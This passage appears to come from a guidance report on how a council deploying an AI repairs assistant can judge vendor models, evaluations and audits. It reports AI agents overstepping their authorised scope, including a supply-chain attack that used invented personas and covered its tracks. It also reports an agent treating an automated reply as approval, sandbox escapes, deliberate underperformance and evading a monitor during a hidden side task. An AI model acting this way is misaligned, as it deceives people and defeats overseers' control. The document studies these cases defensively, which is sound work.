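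In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to compromise software that other people's systems depend on (a supply-chain attack). It wrote malicious code for a public open-source project and invented several people, whom it used to pressure a maintainer to accept it. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

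Several features of the exercise made this behaviour more likely. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the vendors' cyber classifiers, which normally block hacking. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. AISI had not specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people or misusing the internet, though OpenAI adds that the prompt listed the networks they could attack and named several systems as out of bounds. In some runs Mythos 5 misbehaved even though it had what it needed to complete the task as intended. AISI doesn't know how far Mythos 5 understood that its targets were real.

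The headline figure of 10 runs in 122, or 8%, combines models with different rates. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the 10 runs, out of the 43 it took part in (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other, out of 35 (3%). The runs also weren't independent, so the 3/*n* rule and similar calculations don't work on them. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for using its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

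AISI then tested for the same kind of behaviour in an environment simulated entirely by other language models, including the internet and its users, so no real people were at risk. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes these tests of Astra before its public release, again with the cyber classifiers off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed an attack on an out-of-scope target, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and Astra in 29.2%. Astra still occasionally completed such an attack when stricter instructions limited it to a list of local systems.

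Astra often asked for permission first. It got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The same could easily happen at the council. If the assistant emails the repairs team to ask about a £900 booking and receives "Thank you, we have received your message", it might go ahead with the booking. The booking tool should accept approval only from an officer using the approval screen.

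OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope, while AISI found that Astra attacked out-of-scope targets more than four times as often. Both can be right, because OpenAI used workplace tests and replayed coding tasks, which are closer to most customers' work than AISI's hacking exercise. A model's alignment can improve on one kind of task and get worse on another, and neither OpenAI nor AISI tested repairs emails.

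If the council applied AISI's 29.2% to its own 200,000 conversations, it would predict 58,400 supply-chain attacks a year, which is absurd. There are several reasons why the rate doesn't transfer:

- AISI asked the model to attack computers. The council asks it to answer tenants and book engineers.
- AISI's agents worked through many steps with hacking tools and a real or simulated internet. The repairs assistant has a search tool, a reply tool and a booking tool.
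- AISI switched off filters that ordinary customers get.
- The September tests drew on earlier incidents. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, Astra proposed its attack after receiving a summary of previous failed attempts. Scenarios built to bring out a known fault will show it more often than ordinary work does.
- Astra may have noticed signs that its surroundings were simulated and behaved differently because of them. AISI calls this the main limitation of its results, and it could have pushed the rate in either direction.

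The council can't assume that its own rate is lower. A repairs assistant offers far less opportunity for hacking, but it might have a fault that a hacking exercise would never reveal. The council can learn from AISI's work that current models sometimes exceed their instructions persistently and deceptively when a task is difficult. For the repairs assistant, a difficult task might be finding an engineer on Christmas Eve when every approved contractor is busy. The council should include some of these cases in its tests and check whether the assistant reports failure or tries something it shouldn't.

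### What the vendor can examine

Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that an auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs will miss faults that better access could reveal. With the weights, an auditor can calculate which small changes to an input are most likely to cause a failure. The auditor can also examine the model's internal activity, or train it a little further to see whether a suppressed ability returns. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to know how the developer built the model, including its training data, methods and internal test results, to help them decide where to look.

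That is an argument about what auditors need, but it applies equally to a deployer testing its own product.

| Evidence the vendor can examine | What it might reveal | What the council has instead |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and internal activity | A pattern that appears just before the model misbehaves | Nothing |
| Full reasoning | That the model noticed a rule and looked for a way round it | The answer, and sometimes a summary of the reasoning |
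| Training data and rewards | Poisoned documents, or training that rewarded the wrong thing | A general description in the system card |
| Earlier versions of the model | When a behaviour first appeared | The released version |
| Records of use across many customers | The same fault in other products | Its own logs |

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and many colleagues, including Casper, extend the argument from models to companies. They point out that public information rarely reveals the precise conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. They want auditors to see internal records and interview staff as well as examine the model. They also judge that an audit that could rule out serious deception by the company is not yet technically possible. The council therefore can't currently get that degree of confidence, even by paying someone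 else.

Vendors can also miss misaligned behaviour in their initial checks. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use of Mythos Preview as an agent. The most worrying behaviour emerged only afterwards, when Anthropic was monitoring that use. Some of it involved long tasks on networked systems, which are hard to reproduce in a day. If a vendor with access to the model's weights and full reasoning needs to monitor it in use to find such behaviour, the council shouldn't expect to find it by testing a few thousand emails before launch.

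A vendor can also act on problems it finds before customers are exposed to them. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico linked the decision to the kind of behaviour AISI had found in the previous version. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that OpenAI has since put GPT-6.2 Astra on general release.

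The decision is partly reassuring, because OpenAI gave up a planned product launch over a fault that no customer could have found. But it also left customers dependent on OpenAI's judgement of how much overstepping is too much. The council's assistant can spend money, so it needs to stay within its authorised scope. The council doesn't know how close GPT-6 Astra came to OpenAI's limit, or how far GPT-6.2 Astra is from it.

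### Tracing a strange result

Once misbehaviour has appeared in the logs, the council can often learn more by sending the same request again, because it has the full text that it sent to the model. If the dripping-tap email produces an emergency booking in nine out of 10 repeats, something in the text is probably causing it. If it never happens again, the original booking was probably a random error, although the vendor may have changed something in the meantime.

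The council can then remove half of the text, run the request 10 more times, and repeat this with whichever half still causes the booking. With 16 paragraphs and a single cause, this takes four rounds. Even if the council runs both halves each time, the 80 replies cost £2.40. If the cause turns out to be a web-form footer, the council can search its logs for every other email with that footer, check those bookings and remove the footer from future emails. The method is less useful if the cause is a combination of things spread through the email, because cutting the text in half may separate them.

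The council still wouldn't know whether the footer's effect was an accident of training or someone had planted it. It can send the exact text to the vendor, which can check the model's training data and internal activity and look for the same pattern elsewhere. It should also compare the affected bookings. An accident is more likely if they went to whichever contractor was next on the rota, but if they all went to one firm, the council should suspect fraud and investigate the firm as well as the model.

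## Do a model's dangerous capabilities matter to a deployer that does not use them?

The council's logs allowed it to trace a strange booking, but they can't show a skill that the model never uses there. No tenant has asked the repairs assistant to break into a bank, so 200,000 conversations a year provide no evidence about whether the model could do it.

OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber security, the highest level on its scale. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as able to help people make chemical or biological weapons. A council that buys either model to answer emails about boilers also gets that model's dangerous abilities, and has to decide what to write about them in its risk assessment.

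### Why the capability stays out of sight

A capability can stay hidden because nobody asks for it, or because safeguards block it when somebody does. OpenAI gave Astra tasks that called for a proof-of-concept exploit, a program showing that an attacker could use a security flaw. Astra completed 2.4% of them with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue, a form of access for vetted security teams. If the council tried 20 such tasks through ordinary access, it would have about a 60% chance of seeing no successes, and might wrongly conclude that the model lacked the skill.

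A tester who tests Claude Fable 5 for dangerous capabilities might get answers from the older Opus 4.8 instead, because Opus answers whatever Fable's filters block. Those filters look for requests about cyber security, biology and chemistry, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

Testers also need skill in elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a browser's source code, standard research tools, web access, up to 64 helper agents and a goal, but no ideas of their own. Astra took 29 hours to produce a working attack, on a version that turned out to lack some of the real product's protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. A tester who typed a request into a chat window and gave up after ten minutes would not have discovered this capability.

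Professional testers can get different results too. Irregular, an outside security lab, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in one set, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts reported a successful attack on a hardened operating system. The targets and conditions differed, so both reports may be accurate, but a reader who had only Irregular's would have thought Astra less dangerous. A model may also deliberately underperform in tests. OpenAI found that Astra could do this without detection when pushed to.

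### A user who doesn't want a repair

Someone could use the council's repairs assistant to reach the model behind it for free. This risk to the council is probably small, because most people with bad intentions can use ChatGPT instead. The assistant would be more attractive to someone whose own account the vendor has banned, since the vendor would see only the council's account.

The vendor's filters would still apply, but OpenAI thinks any model of this type is likely to have some universal jailbreaks, meaning techniques that defeat its safeguards across many kinds of request. OpenAI also plans for users who divide a harmful project into innocent-looking steps and spread them over several accounts and products. If one of those steps reached the council, nobody there would recognise it as part of a harmful project.

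The council can measure how often the assistant helps with harmless requests that have nothing to do with repairs. It might send 300 requests for limericks, homework answers and short computer programs. If the assistant helps with 200 of them, its users, including any who intend harm, have something close to a general-purpose model. If it declines nearly all of them, misuse is harder, though a determined user may still manage it. Requiring a login and limiting the number of messages per tenant would also make misuse harder.

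Misuse by one person could also interrupt the service for everybody. OpenAI can restrict or ban an account whose traffic looks dangerous, and the council may have only one account. OpenAI lets API customers attach a "safety identifier" to each request so that it can act against a single end user instead. The council could send a random code for each tenant and keep the list linking codes to names itself. The codes would still be personal data, so they belong in the impact assessment.

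### What the assistant's tools can reach

An agent can use a hacking skill that nobody asked it to use. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) treats unauthorised action by the model and misuse by a malicious person as separate routes to severe harm. AISI's incident in July showed that such unauthorised action can happen.

The damage a model can do depends on how able it is, how inclined it is to overstep, and what it can reach. A more able model isn't always more inclined to overstep. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in a hacking benchmark and added tempting targets that were off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra, the better hacker, never did. OpenAI ran these tests without its production cyber safeguards, and Astra looked much worse in AISI's later simulations. The council can't tell which result applies to its own service, so it has to concentrate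 on what the assistant can reach.

The council's exposure is small at present because the assistant can search, reply and book, but can't run programs or open web pages. The exposure would grow if a developer let the model run small programs to read tenants' attachments. Developers normally confine such programs in a sandbox, an isolated area with no access to the rest of the system. OpenAI set Astra 22 challenges based on the kind of software it uses for this purpose. Astra defeated 10, including four of the five programs for running code and one of the three for controlling outgoing traffic. GPT-5.6 Sol defeated one of the 22. OpenAI has further layers of protection around this software, but a council with a single sandbox would not.

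The council does not need the model to check what the assistant can access. An engineer can sign in with the assistant's account and try to open the payroll system, an administrator's page and an outside website. Every attempt should fail. The engineer can also leave a fake password in a file that the search tool can read. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use this password, so any attempt to use it, by the model or an intruder, should raise an alarm.

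A weaker model may also reduce the risk. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) describes tests of whether a model could complete a harmful side task during an assigned job without an automated monitor catching it. On one test where the monitor couldn't read the model's reasoning, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model for high-volume work, succeeded 6% of the time, partly because it often declined to try. The council often can't read the model's reasoning either, so these results are a good argument for choosing the least capable model that handles repairs emails well enough.

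### When the deployer retrains the model

Suppose the council fine-tunes the model on 5,000 of its officers' best replies, so that the assistant sounds more like them. The vendor adjusted the model's weights to teach it to refuse dangerous requests, and fine-tuning adjusts them again. The council's examples all show an officer doing what a tenant asked, so the model may learn to comply more readily with everyone.

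Qi and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning a model on a small number of harmful examples removed much of its tendency to refuse harmful requests (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*). Ordinary, harmless training data also weakened that tendency, but less. The models they tested are now old, and vendors can screen customers' training data, so the effect may be smaller today. But a council that fine-tunes a model can no longer assume that the system card describes it.

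Filters outside the model would remain, but they might be less effective. One of OpenAI's filters checks the model's internal activity for warning patterns, and OpenAI tunes it separately for each model because the patterns differ. Fine-tuning might also change these patterns, so the council should ask the vendor whether it readjusts and retests its filters for customers' fine-tuned models.

The repairs assistant is exposed to this route only if the council fine-tunes the model. The council can usually get the same style without changing the weights by putting a few sample replies in the system prompt. If it does fine-tune, it can send 500 mildly improper requests, such as asking for a forged gas safety certificate, to both the original and fine-tuned models. If the fine-tuned model answers 20 requests that the original refused, and refuses four that the original answered, the paired test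 gives z = (20 − 4) ÷ √24, or about 3.3. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, and the council should go back to the original model. Finding no change would be reassuring about forged certificates but would provide little evidence about weapons.

### Why the council can't test for the dangerous skills

Testing for dangerous capabilities takes resources that few deployers have.

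| What the tests need | What Astra's testers had | What the council has |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | OpenAI's security researchers, Irregular, and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio | An IT team and housing officers |
| A model that doesn't refuse | "Helpful-only" versions, with filters off for capability tests | The public API |
| Secure facilities | Isolated systems, without public internet access in Irregular's case | A test copy of the repairs assistant |
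| Computing power | An estimated 200,000 chip-hours for one part of the search for jailbreaks | £6,000 a year for the whole service |
| Permission | An agreement with OpenAI | The vendor's standard terms |

OpenAI also hired four private firms to attack Astra's safeguards and showed them which layer had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. Since four specialist firms failed even with that help, the council would learn almost nothing if its own attempts also failed.

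The council might not be allowed to try to bypass the model's safeguards. In 2025, OpenAI's terms prohibited customers from bypassing its safety measures, and Anthropic's usage policy prohibited jailbreaking its models to get harmful output without prior authorisation. Asking plainly for a forged certificate and recording the refusal is different from trying to bypass a safeguard, but a large batch of such requests could still get the account flagged. The council should get the vendor's written agreement beforehand.

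The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to access a computer knowing that the access is unauthorised. The council can authorise attacks on its own systems, but not on the vendor's servers or other systems an agent might reach during a test. If an agent escaped the test environment without warning, the council's staff probably would not have had the knowledge that the offence requires. They would be in a weaker position if they had seen it happen once and then restarted the test. How a court would treat either case is uncertain, because the Act was written long before AI agents existed. At the end of 2025 the Act had no specific defence for good-faith security research, although ministers had said they were considering one.

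Testing whether a model will give out weapons information could cause legal trouble if the model does so. Under the Terrorism Act 2000, a person can commit an offence by recording information likely to be useful to a terrorist, unless they have a reasonable excuse. If a housing officer got a model to write out such information, the council's logs would contain a record of it.

Brundage and colleagues want governments and developers to create safe harbours to protect researchers and auditors who test in good faith and follow good practice. That would remove some of the legal risk for specialists, but the council's IT team would still lack specialist expertise.

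### What a customer should infer from "Critical" and "CB-1"

OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. The rating describes what Astra can do with the right tools and access, and ordinary customers don't get that access. It doesn't imply that the council's assistant is likely to start hacking.

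The council should infer from the rating that its ordinary security weaknesses matter more. An old server that nobody has updated is a bigger problem if an agent on the same network can find its flaws by itself. The server would still be at risk from outside attackers using similar models if the council cancelled the repairs assistant. Most of the council's response to the rating therefore belongs in its general cyber security plan.

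OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may stop legitimate work, including work that has no obvious connection with cyber security. ChatGPT users may get a chance to review the action and continue, but a task run through the API stops. The council's software needs to detect a stopped task and pass the tenant's email to an officer. Otherwise, the family with the baby could be left waiting with no engineer booked.

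A model reaches Anthropic's CB-1 threshold if it could significantly help someone with only basic technical training make a known kind of chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached this threshold but not the higher ones. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, which examines a different Claude model, describes a model at the next threshold, CB-2, as able to replace the very specialised expertise that a well-resourced team needs to make a novel weapon.

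CB-1 has little bearing on how the assistant handles a broken boiler. The council can't avoid it by choosing a cheaper Claude model, because Anthropic treats Haiku 5.5 as CB-1 too. Haiku is the small model that suits the council best, but there is less evidence about its chemical and biological abilities, because Anthropic tested them only with automated tests, without the human experts and participants it uses for more advanced models.

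The safeguards also differ, as those on Opus 5.5 restrict some biology research that could be used for good or harm, and those on Haiku 5.5 do not. A university laboratory would need to find out whether Opus 5.5 refuses its legitimate work. For the council, the nearest equivalent would be a refusal to help a tenant who feels ill after mixing two cleaning products. In SecureBio's tests, Astra with its safeguards on allowed 95.3% of harmless biology requests, compared with 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Tenants' questions will probably cause fewer false alarms than biologists' questions, but the council should include a few dozen such questions from tenants in its tests.

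The two vendors' labels don't measure the same thing, so the council can't use them to decide which company's model is safer. The labels also go out of date. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after a few days of new results, the company could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September. Anthropic's July system card for Claude Opus 5 assessed the model's alignment risk as very low. In August, Anthropic raised its general estimate of that risk to low because of what happened in cyber security tests. The council should record the date of any rating it cites.

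### Whose responsibility is it?

Some people place the main responsibility for these hazards on vendors and governments. The AI Now Institute, a US research group, argued in a 2023 policy brief on the EU's AI Act that developers of general-purpose AI should not be able to escape responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer. OpenAI accepts much of this for Astra, and writes that its responsibility "extends across training, evaluation, and deployment". Narayan, the UK's AI minister, wants the state to check developers' judgement. None of the three says that deployers have no duties.

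The case for leaving dangerous capabilities to the vendor is strong. Astra could hack before the council signed a contract, and still could if the council cancelled it. Only the vendor can change the weights or look for one person's activity across many customers. If thousands of deployers each had to check the same model for weapons knowledge, they would do it badly and learn little.

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defences against misuse should mainly sit outside the model, because a model often lacks the context to determine whether a request is harmful. A request for a persuasive email to a bank's customers, for example, might come from the bank or from a fraudster. Their argument covers protections such as email filters as well as the companies that deploy AI, and it applies well to the council. The council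 knows that nobody needs help probing a computer network to get a repair done, so it can refuse such requests with almost no effect on legitimate users. A vendor can't refuse them as easily, because its customers include security professionals.

OpenAI has trained Astra with a stricter setting in which the model refuses most cyber work that has both good and harmful uses. OpenAI applies this setting to accounts it considers higher risk. The council could ask for the same setting, and would lose nothing by having it.

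Deployers can also make a model more dangerous through the tools they give it. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 more susceptible to misuse in some settings where they operated a computer. In some of those tests, the models knowingly gave small amounts of help with chemical weapons. A deployer that uses a model in such a setting takes on a risk that a text-only service may not have.

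Deployers also cannot assume that vendors have addressed all other risks. Stelling and colleagues found that most vendors' safety frameworks scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. For loss of control, vendors mostly described research they hoped to do. Some had weakened earlier commitments without clearly explaining why. Stelling and colleagues also point out that deployers may inherit operational or liability risks from vendors.

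The more convincing position is that deployers share responsibility, but only for the risk their own decisions add. Suppose a banned user gets dangerous advice through the repairs assistant. The vendor is responsible for a model that could give the advice and a filter that missed it. The council is responsible if it let people use the assistant without logging in and never checked whether the assistant would answer questions unrelated to repairs. The council could have fixed both problems in a few days without any knowledge of weapons.

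## Can evidence from independent evaluators fill the gap?

The council has only the vendor's word for most of what it can't test, but independent evaluators have examined some of the same models with much better access than a customer gets. In the UK, the obvious starting point is AISI, which receives many frontier models before release, can have the vendors' safeguards switched off, and publishes some of its results for free.

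### What an AISI report contains

AISI's report of 1 December 2026 is a good example. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with help from SpecterOps, a US security firm, and the NCSC helped review the design. AISI gave each model a computer with attack tools and a connection to the network, but no password. The model had to obtain the secret that would give it control of the research department's Windows machines. AISI gave no hints about the route and had not planted any weaknesses.

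GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours, presumably in one fast run. That is about a third of the median time, so anyone relying on that article alone would overestimate the model's usual speed.

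The report also describes the test conditions in detail, which a deployer needs as much as the results. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection, but no security team was watching it. AISI had turned off some Windows defences because they didn't work well on its simulated machines, and a misconfigured router let the models reach inner systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI nevertheless calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools, a bigger budget or a human helper might improve the results. That floor applies to the models' skill, but their chance of success against a real, defended organisation could be much lower.

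The council can act on this evidence whichever model it buys. TRT Haber reports that the NCSC considers cyber risk assessments from 2025 or earlier probably out of date, and advises disconnecting anything that doesn't need the internet. If the council's general assessment dates from 2024, the council should redo it.

The report adds much less to the case for the repairs assistant, because AISI chose the goal, tools and budget, none of which resembles the council's set-up. The model may also differ. OpenAI told reporters that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has tighter safeguards.

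### Why AISI won't test the repairs assistant

AISI's remit doesn't cover customers' products. In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government described AISI's scope as security risks from advanced AI and developers' evaluations, "as opposed to assurance across the entire AI value chain". In a written answer in April 2026, Narayan said regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use, while AISI gathered evidence about risks for the government. By then AISI had tested more than 30 models.

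Specialist evaluators are few, so it makes sense for them to test models, because thousands of organisations can use the results of one good test. Testing the council's system prompt would help only the council.

AISI is also unlikely to focus on the models that suit the council best. Its director, Henry de Zoete, said it aims to test models that "represent industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Neither GPT-6 Luna nor Claude Haiku 5.5 is an obvious example.

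If the council finds no AISI report on its model, it has learned almost nothing about the model's safety. Narayan said in a written answer on 14 January 2026 that, for commercial and security reasons, the government does not give a running commentary on which models AISI is testing, and that AISI publishes where it can. AISI may never have tested the model, or may have found something too sensitive to publish. "AISI has raised no concerns" may therefore be true, but it doesn't belong in a risk assessment as evidence of safety.

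### How AISI's access came and went

AISI relies on vendors to volunteer their models. It has no legal power to demand them, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026).

This became a practical problem on 1 September 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without giving it to AISI first. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays the Financial Times' account that this was the first major model withheld from AISI before launch, and that comparable US organisations had received it. AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release days earlier.

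On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg (Business Standard, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed the request (The Business Times, *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*). The next day, Narayan announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, but he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

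Cavanaugh and Camilleri say access was restored after 17 days, but it is unclear how much AISI lost in that time. The Indian Express notes that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. Anthropic told AISI that no organisation outside the US had Mythos 5.1 when it launched, but gave no public reason, so the White House request may or may not be why.

The timing matters to the council because three models it might consider, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, came out on 22 September. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a senior US official saying the policy had applied to "every new frontier model that comes out". A customer can't tell from this whether AISI saw any of the three before release.

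The council should use AISI's findings when they exist, but requiring an AISI test before every upgrade would be unwise. A decision in Washington could then stop the council from replacing a model that its vendor was about to retire.

### How far could an audit go?

Brundage and colleagues, who argue for auditing whole companies, want private auditors to do more than a government institute can. In January 2026 they proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer deserves. The first four columns of the table below summarise their proposal, and the last applies it to the council.

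| Level | What the auditor gets | What it still takes on trust | When feasible, as judged in January 2026 | What the council could infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks or a few months of API access to several versions, with filters on or off, and some internal documents | Most of what the company tells it | Already, with early pilots done | Whether standard tests found dangerous abilities in the audited version |
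| AAL-2, moderate | Months of partial access to internals, samples of training logs, incident records and staff interviews | That its samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving it | Early to mid-2026, with investment | Whether the company really ran the tests it reported, and whether customers were getting the audited model |
| AAL-3, high | Years of access to all models, training data and relevant staff | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 | That most serious concealment would have come to light |
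| AAL-4, very high | Continuous access, tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | That nobody has found a wholly new way to cheat | Possibly late 2027 | That even a determined deception would probably have failed |

An AAL-1 auditor works mostly through an API, as the council does, but can compare several versions of the model, read its reasoning and switch off the filters. A favourable finding might be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyber attack. The auditor could still miss an ability that takes great skill to draw out, and would probably miss anything the company had deliberately hidden.

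AAL-2 would help the council more. The auditor reruns a sample of the company's own evaluations, so the council would rely less on the assumption that a vendor reported its results honestly and competently. The auditor also builds a statistical signature of the audited model and checks it against the model in service, which the council's own drift check can't do. An AAL-2 audit could therefore have established whether the March baseline came from the right model.

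No customer of the council's size could afford to commission its own audit. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The lowest figure, about £230,000, is what the council would spend on the model in 38 years. Split among 1,000 customers, it would be £230 each, which is a good reason for customers to press for audits together. Brundage and colleagues want governments to write audit requirements into public procurement, and a national purchasing agreement for councils could include such a requirement.

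Some outside testing since January has had features of AAL-1. AISI ran Zero Energy with the safeguards off, and Irregular and SecureBio tested Astra for OpenAI. These tests provide independent evidence about particular abilities and safeguards, but an AAL-1 audit would also include reviewing the company's internal documents and interviewing staff about who makes safety decisions. The date by which AAL-2 was forecast to be feasible has also passed, but the forecast doesn't show that anyone has carried out an audit at that level.

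### Reading an audit from the outside

A correct audit can mislead a customer who reads too much into it. Brundage and colleagues call one version of this "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor finds that a company's flagship model is well controlled but does not examine a riskier model elsewhere in the company. If the council uses Haiku 5.5, it can learn something about Anthropic's habits from an audit of Opus 5.5, but not much about Haiku.

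The vendor might also change its filters or routing soon after the audit. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to state its assumptions and to expire automatically if any of them stops being true. The council can apply this rule to any outside evidence it uses. For example, it would note next to AISI's result for GPT-6.2 Astra that the tests used a pre-release version with safeguards off, and that the entry needs replacing when the council changes model.

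The council should also find out who set the assessment's terms. When an assessment uses confidential information, the developer can often influence its timing, its scope and what the assessor publishes. Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay for audits at AAL-3, but not at the lower levels. They think an auditor should, like a financial auditor, draw an adverse conclusion if a vendor refuses access without a good reason. The council could reasonably do the same when a vendor won't say whether anyone independent has examined its model.

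### Testing a model without seeing it

Vendors reasonably object to giving outsiders deep access, since stolen weights could cost them billions. Evaluators worry that a vendor could train its next model on the test questions if it sees them.

A secure enclave is meant to satisfy both the vendor and the evaluator. It is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its contents in memory so that even the machine's owner can't read them. The hardware first produces a signed statement of which software is running, which both parties can check. The vendor then loads the model, and the evaluator loads its questions and the program that marks the answers. The enclave runs the test and releases only the results they agreed to share.

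AISI and Anthropic have piloted this with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, using Nvidia's H100 chips. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that the pilot had covered only small systems that weren't in commercial use. Running a leading model this way would presumably be slower and harder.

The immediate benefit to the council would be small, because it can already send its repairs emails through the API, and an enclave would mainly stop the vendor from reading them. A specialist would gain more, by being able to run tests that need the weights without being able to copy them. The signed statement might eventually help customers too. If it included a digital fingerprint of the weights, and the vendor also served customers from enclaves, the council could check that the live model's fingerprint matched the tested one. The vendor would have to rebuild part of its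 service to allow this, and the check would not improve a poor set of test questions.

### When the assurer's client doesn't have the information either

The council could hire a UK assurance firm instead of waiting for an audit of the vendor. In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government identified poor access to information as one of four barriers facing such firms, and promised a consortium to work on it. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* reports the launch in June 2026. BCS, the professional body for IT, leads the consortium, and the technologist Emma McGuigan chairs it.

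Its first-year tasks include mapping what information assurers need for different kinds of work, and developing a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of skills. The first year runs to about June 2027, so it was about halfway through in December 2026. The map is meant to lead to guidelines for organisations that hire assurers, but the government has said only that it will later explore ways to put those guidelines into practice.

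The roadmap mostly concerns a client that has the information but hesitates to share it. The client may fear for its trade secrets, worry about revealing too much, or keep such poor records that it can't find what the assurer wants. Better guidelines could help with all of these problems.

But suppose the council is willing to share everything it has. It gives its assurer several items on the roadmap's list: the limits on the assistant's use, a sample of emails and replies, its own change records and its governance documents. The list also includes the training data, the algorithm and the model's parameters, but the council has none of these, nor the vendor's records of changes to the model. Signing a confidentiality agreement with the assurer would not give the assurer any more information about the parameters than the council has.

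The government recognises elsewhere in the roadmap that assurance firms lack insight into how developers build AI, but treats this mainly as an obstacle to inventing new assurance tools. For a closed model, the consortium's map would be much more useful if it recorded who holds each piece of information and whether the client has any right to it. Vendors would find it harder to ignore a standard list of questions backed by many customers than an email from one council.

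The council may also struggle to judge the assurer. When the government published the roadmap, no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body, was issuing certificates of competence in AI assurance. The roadmap also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could themselves cause harm.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri would like AISI to help set requirements for assurance firms, which UKAS could then certify. They accept that this goes beyond AISI's current remit and would need a political decision, and they warn against overstretching its technical staff. Their proposal focuses particularly on critical national infrastructure, so a housing-repairs assistant would be a low priority.

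The council can already use Inspect, AISI's open-source framework for writing and running evaluations, which institutes in several other countries also use. If the council's developers wrote the repairs tests in Inspect, an assurer could rerun them on its own machines and add harder ones. This would provide an independent check on the application, the part of the system that the council can let anyone inspect.

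### How engineers borrow evidence about a part

Engineers in other industries regularly rely on parts they didn't design and can't fully inspect. One example is the flame-failure device in a tenant's boiler, which shuts off the gas if the flame goes out. Its maker might guarantee that it closes the valve within, say, 60 seconds, with a stated failure rate, provided that the temperature and gas pressure stay within certain limits. The boiler manufacturer has to show that its boiler keeps the device within those limits and that 60 seconds is fast enough to prevent a dangerous build-up of gas.

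The logic is short. Let A be the conditions of use, G the supplier's guarantee, D the rest of the design and S the safety property that the finished product needs:

supplier shows: A ⇒ G

integrator shows: A, and (G and D) ⇒ S

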